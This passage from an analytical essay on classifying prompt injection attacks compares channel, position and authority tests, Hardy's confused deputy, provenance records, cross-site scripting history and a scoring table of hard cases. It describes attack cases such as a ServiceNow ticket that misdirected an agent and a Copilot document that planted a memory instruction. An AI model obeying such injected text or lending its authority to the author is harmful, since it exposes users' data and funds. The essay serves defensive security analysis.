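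A running system has an additional problem because it has to act before any investigation. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) describe the functions, which they call *oracles*, that a system would need to recognise an attack as it happens. One would identify which inputs contained the instructions that the agent followed. Another would trace where those inputs came from, and three more would assess the objectives of the user's prompt, the agent's past steps and its next action. Siu and colleagues use the oracles to specify what information is necessary, much as cryptographers use idealised components to analyse a protocol, and don't claim that anyone can build perfect versions. A real system can't look this information up and has to infer it from what happens inside a neural network.

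### Provenance as a substitute

An application cannot observe who wrote a text, but it can record the text's provenance, such as whether it came from the keyboard, the clipboard, a link or a tool. A supporter of the position test can therefore use provenance as a proxy for the attacker's position while the system runs, and leave authorship to a later investigation.

This works well for links, because few users write to their own assistant through them, but less well for the clipboard, which also holds users' own drafts.

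A record of provenance can also disappear as text moves between agents. Suppose a support agent reports that a customer claims to have a manager's approval for a refund, but that it has not checked this. The next agent shortens the report to "the manager approved the refund", which drops the warning. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) isolates this loss in an experiment that removes only the wording that marks the claim as unverified, while keeping the action and the claim of authorisation fixed. It examines whether ordinary handoffs preserve what a later monitor needs to interpret the claim. Most work on prompt injection looks for text that an attacker has added, and that search would find nothing here.

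A designer could treat all text without a record as untrusted. This is safer, but if an earlier agent had dropped the evidence of a manager's approval, the second agent would refuse a legitimate refund.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of systems with several agents, proposes a record of permissions in which every agent's authority can be cryptographically traced to a permission from a human. That would expose an agent with invented permissions. In the attack on ServiceNow, however, the record-management agent legitimately had the administrator's rights. Tracing its authority would lead to the administrator, while tracing the instruction would lead to the attacker's ticket. Neither record looks wrong alone, so somebody has to compare them to see the attack.

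### The confused deputy

That comparison is the authority test, which checks whether a system, in obeying a text, used more authority than the text's author has. It builds on an old idea in computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write there.

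According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and "no way to keep them apart". It should have used its own permission to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output. Checking the file's name would not have been a good fix, because some users might have legitimate reasons to send output to that directory. Tymshare's engineers added a command that let the compiler choose which authority to use, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, each of which identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. To send output to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it, and would not have had one.

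The person who named the billing file was an ordinary user of the compiler, so the case counts as direct under the position test. It may not have been an attack, because Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm. The ServiceNow ticket was an indirect attack by someone who certainly meant harm. Under the authority test, both cases have the same fault, since each program used a permission on behalf of someone who lacked it.

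David C recommends viewing prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, but warns that developers can only reduce the risk and limit the damage, because a language model is "inherently confusable". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, as capabilities would have repaired the compiler. David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the stranger could not use.

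The rule does not require anyone to decide whether the email is a direct or an indirect injection. However, it would, for example, stop an assistant that has read a supplier's invoice from paying it, so the user would have to approve the payment separately. The rule also fails to cover pasted text if the application assumes that the user wrote it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that developers ask what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to exercise, as well as whether they can block hostile text. Limiting that authority is only part of the solution, because untrusted content can still misdirect an agent within those limits.

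A person's authority usually covers only certain decisions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that a web page's author may decide what the page contains, and a tool's provider may decide what data it returns, but neither may change the user's task. The authority test therefore has to check whether a particular instruction falls within what its author is entitled to decide.

The test does not sort attacks into direct and indirect, but Siu and colleagues use a similar idea to define both. They say an indirect injection occurs when an agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and its action does not serve the user's objective. A direct injection occurs when an authorised user's input conflicts with an objective set at a higher level, such as in the system prompt, which roughly means that the user has exceeded their authority.

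The condition about the user's objective keeps these definitions from classifying every useful instruction as an attack. Siu and colleagues criticise an earlier definition that counts any data containing a prompt as an injection. Priya's note in the planning document would be an injection by that definition, although it helped Nadia's assistant find the current prices.

A line that a user pastes unknowingly is again hard to classify. If its source is the person who sent the message, it comes from an authorised user. The line might then make the model leak that user's own telephone number without conflicting with anything in the system prompt, so neither definition would apply and the theft would not count as an injection. If the source is the stranger who wrote the line, the injection is indirect. Siu and colleagues allow an input to have more than one source, but the system needs some way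 to find out about the stranger.

Users can also lend authority to text, which complicates the authority test. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts a model's internal activations to suppress a pattern associated with obeying injected text. This pattern was weak or absent when the legitimate part of the context included an instruction to follow a document's instructions, so the defence excludes such cases. In a control experiment, merely mentioning instructions did not have the same effect, which showed that the difference depended on granted authority. This suggests that models represent granted authority in some form, which is encouraging for the test. But the job seeker with the borrowed prompt also granted authority, because a stranger had deceived them, and the defence would presumably not react.

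An attacker can also try to influence the model by claiming authority. In the same experiments, gpt-oss-20b obeyed injected text more often as the claims became stronger, while Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air were most susceptible to wording that was firm but not the strongest tested. A model's behaviour is thus a poor guide to how much authority an author holds, so someone has to decide that beforehand and put it in the system's rules.

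### Recording several attributes

Another option is to describe an attack with several terms instead of one. Damianakis and Psounis record placement as one detail of an attack's delivery, along with the channel, the medium, whether the text is hidden from human readers, and the number of conversational turns.

Chang and colleagues go further and record nine properties, each with two possible values:

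| Property | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Does the system's policy trust the source? | Untrusted or trusted |
| Fragmentation | Does the attack need more than one piece of text? | Single-payload or multi-payload |
| Presentation visibility | Does the user's view show the text? | Visible or hidden |
| Instruction interpretability | Can a reviewer understand it without decoding or translation? | Directly interpretable or transformation required |
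| Conditionality | Does it wait for a stated condition? | Unconditional or conditional |
| Agent state modification | Is it meant to change what the agent keeps for later tasks? | Non agent modifying or agent modifying |
| Topic relation | Does it concern the subject of the user's task? | Off-topic or on-topic |
| Intended effect | Is it meant to change the agent's choice of actions, or only their content? | Tool-selection or content-only manipulation |
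| Original-task completion | Does the attacker want the user's task completed? | Task disrupting or task preserving |

This gives 2⁹, or 512, possible descriptions. Each property has to affect what a defence covers and express something that the others do not fully capture. Chang and colleagues label an instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads it, because the same sentence can be material to summarise under one request and a legitimate command under another, as with the conference organiser's email.

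An attack on Microsoft's Copilot shows what the extra properties add. Someone planted an instruction in a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as requested and asked whether the summary had been useful. Either a positive or a negative reply then caused it to save a malicious instruction in its memory, which affected later conversations. Under both the channel test and the position test, this attack is simply "indirect". Chang and colleagues classify it as conditional, agent modifying and task preserving, among other things. A defender can infer from these labels that checking the summary would reveal nothing wrong, and that deleting the document afterwards would not remove the stored instruction.

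The scheme has gaps where the terms "direct" and "indirect" cause the most trouble. It leaves out direct user instructions, so it cannot describe hostile text in a user's message. It records whether the system trusts a source, but not who wrote the text or whether an unsuspecting person carried it. Several of its labels describe the attacker's intent, so they stay the same when a model's behavior varies between runs, but they cannot apply to accidents. Chang and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they suggest that the spread of an injection between agents might deserve its own property. By their criteria, the slot and the carrier arguably deserve their own properties too.

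Labelling more properties also requires more judgements. Chang and colleagues had language models label 1,049 cases and compared the results with human labels. In one case, a user wanted to pay a bill, and the injected text contained an instruction to make a separate bank transfer that would disclose which music service the user subscribed to. GPT-5.6-Luna labelled this on-topic because both involved a payment, whereas the human label was off-topic because the payments had different purposes. The automated system did not label the source, which is the property closest to the attacker's position, because the researchers had not assessed which sources each system trusts.

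### What happened to cross-site scripting

Web security researchers have already had to fix a set of names that mixed two questions. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets code to run in a victim's browser as if it came from a trusted website. In *stored* XSS, the website saves the attacker's text, for example in a forum post, and later shows it to other visitors. In *reflected* XSS, the website immediately repeats part of the visitor's own request, such as a search term in a link. In 2005 Amit Klein added *DOM-based* XSS, in which the server sends the usual page but a script in that page handles untrusted data unsafely. It is named after the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal model of a page.

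OWASP's *Types of XSS* explains that people long treated stored, reflected and DOM-based XSS as three separate types, although they overlap. "Stored" and "reflected" describe how the text arrives, while "DOM-based" describes where the faulty code runs, so one attack can be both stored and DOM-based. Because of this overlap, researchers began in about mid-2012 to distinguish *server* XSS, where the faulty code runs on the server, from *client* XSS, where it runs in the browser. Each can be stored or reflected, which gives four types.

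The new division also helps developers choose a defence. For server XSS, the main defence is to encode untrusted text so that the browser displays it instead of running it. For client XSS, developers should use JavaScript functions that are safe with untrusted data, wherever the data came from.

Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025) still uses all three of the old names to explain which reports the company accepts. But Microsoft rates a flaw's severity by how sensitive the data is and what the victim has to do. An attack that steals login sessions without any action by the victim is critical, and one that requires the victim to do something is usually rated a level lower.

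This history supports asking about the slot and the author separately, as in the grid for the shop's chatbot. It gives less support to using the attacker's position as the main criterion, since neither side of the XSS grid concerns who the attacker is. But XSS researchers have less need to record the attacker's position, because the attacker is normally someone other than the person whose browser runs the code. In prompt injection, the attacker may be the user or someone else, so recording it is more useful.

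The exception is self-XSS, in which the victim pastes the hostile code themselves. Google's *Do-it-yourself XSS* states that the company does not treat this as a security bug. Many reports of self-XSS come from people who have altered a page in their own browser, which gives them no access to anyone else's data. An attacker may also persuade a victim to paste code into the browser's developer tools, but Google argues that a web application could do nothing to prevent this. Microsoft excludes such cases too, because they depend on the user's deliberate actions.

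It would be a mistake for a company to use the same reasoning to reject every report about pasted prompts. A chat box belongs to the application and pasting into it is ordinary use, whereas developer tools are outside the website's control and most people never open them. The application can mark pasted text, limit what the model does after reading it, or ask before sending data elsewhere. Google declines to call self-XSS a bug in its websites, but it still tries to protect people from it. Its *How Chrome DevTools helps to defend against self-XSS attacks* describes a warning dialog that the browser shows when a user pastes, which developers can switch off.

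The comparison with XSS also fails when it comes to defences. Browsers have fixed rules for what counts as code, so a developer who encodes text correctly can rely on the browser not to run it. No encoding gives the same assurance for a language model. Better names can help a developer see which slot needs protection, but the developer will still lack a defence as dependable as the one for server XSS.

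### Eight hard cases scored

The table scores the position test and the three rival schemes on cases from the earlier sections. A score of 2 means the scheme gives a settled answer, 1 means the answer depends on a further definition or decision, and 0 means it gives no answer. The scores assume an investigator who knows all the facts. The scores in the last column also assume a record of the author, the carrier and the slot, which Chang and colleagues would have to add to their scheme.

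| Case | Channel test | Position test | Authority test | Several attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction that a user overlooks in a paste | 2: direct | 2: indirect | 2: author has no authority | 2 |
| Borrowed prompt that the user wants obeyed | 2: direct | 2: indirect | 1: depends on how far the user's consent goes | 2 |
| Message forged by a link | 2: direct | 1: indirect if the account holder is the user | 2: author has no authority | 2 |
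| Nadia's sentence with Victor's address | 2: indirect | 1: indirect if the author of the harmful part counts | 2: Victor may not choose the recipient | 2 |
| Non-owner who asks an agent for its owner's emails | 1: depends on where the software puts messages | 1: depends on who is the user | 2: no right to the emails | 2 |
| Hostile line in a repository's instruction file | 1: depends on the folder | 2: indirect | 1: depends on what the project may decide | 2 |
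| Blog comment repeated in ChatGPT's own reply | 0: no label for this slot | 2: indirect | 2: author has no authority | 2 |
| Command created by a faulty summary | 1: depends on where the summary goes | 0: no attacker | 2: a fault without an attack | 1: no author to record |
| Total out of 16 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

The tie between the channel and position tests is weak evidence that they work equally well, because a different choice of cases could favour either. The position test also benefits from the assumption that the investigator knows everything. With only an ordinary chat log, it would do worse than the channel test. The attacker's position is therefore a poor sole definition, though whoever handles an incident still needs to know it.

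Recording several attributes was almost certain to score well, because it doesn't require classifying each case as either direct or indirect. But a company deciding whether to accept a vulnerability report would still need a rule for making that decision from the recorded attributes.

The authority test could supply that rule. It works best where the position test's answer depends on who counts as the user. The researcher on Discord, for example, had no right to the owner's emails under either definition of "user". However, the authority test doesn't show where to put a filter, and its score depends on somebody having decided who may ask for what. Victor's case is easy only because nobody had allowed him to choose where Nadia's emails go. If he were her manager and the company had no rule about such orders, the score would fall to 1.
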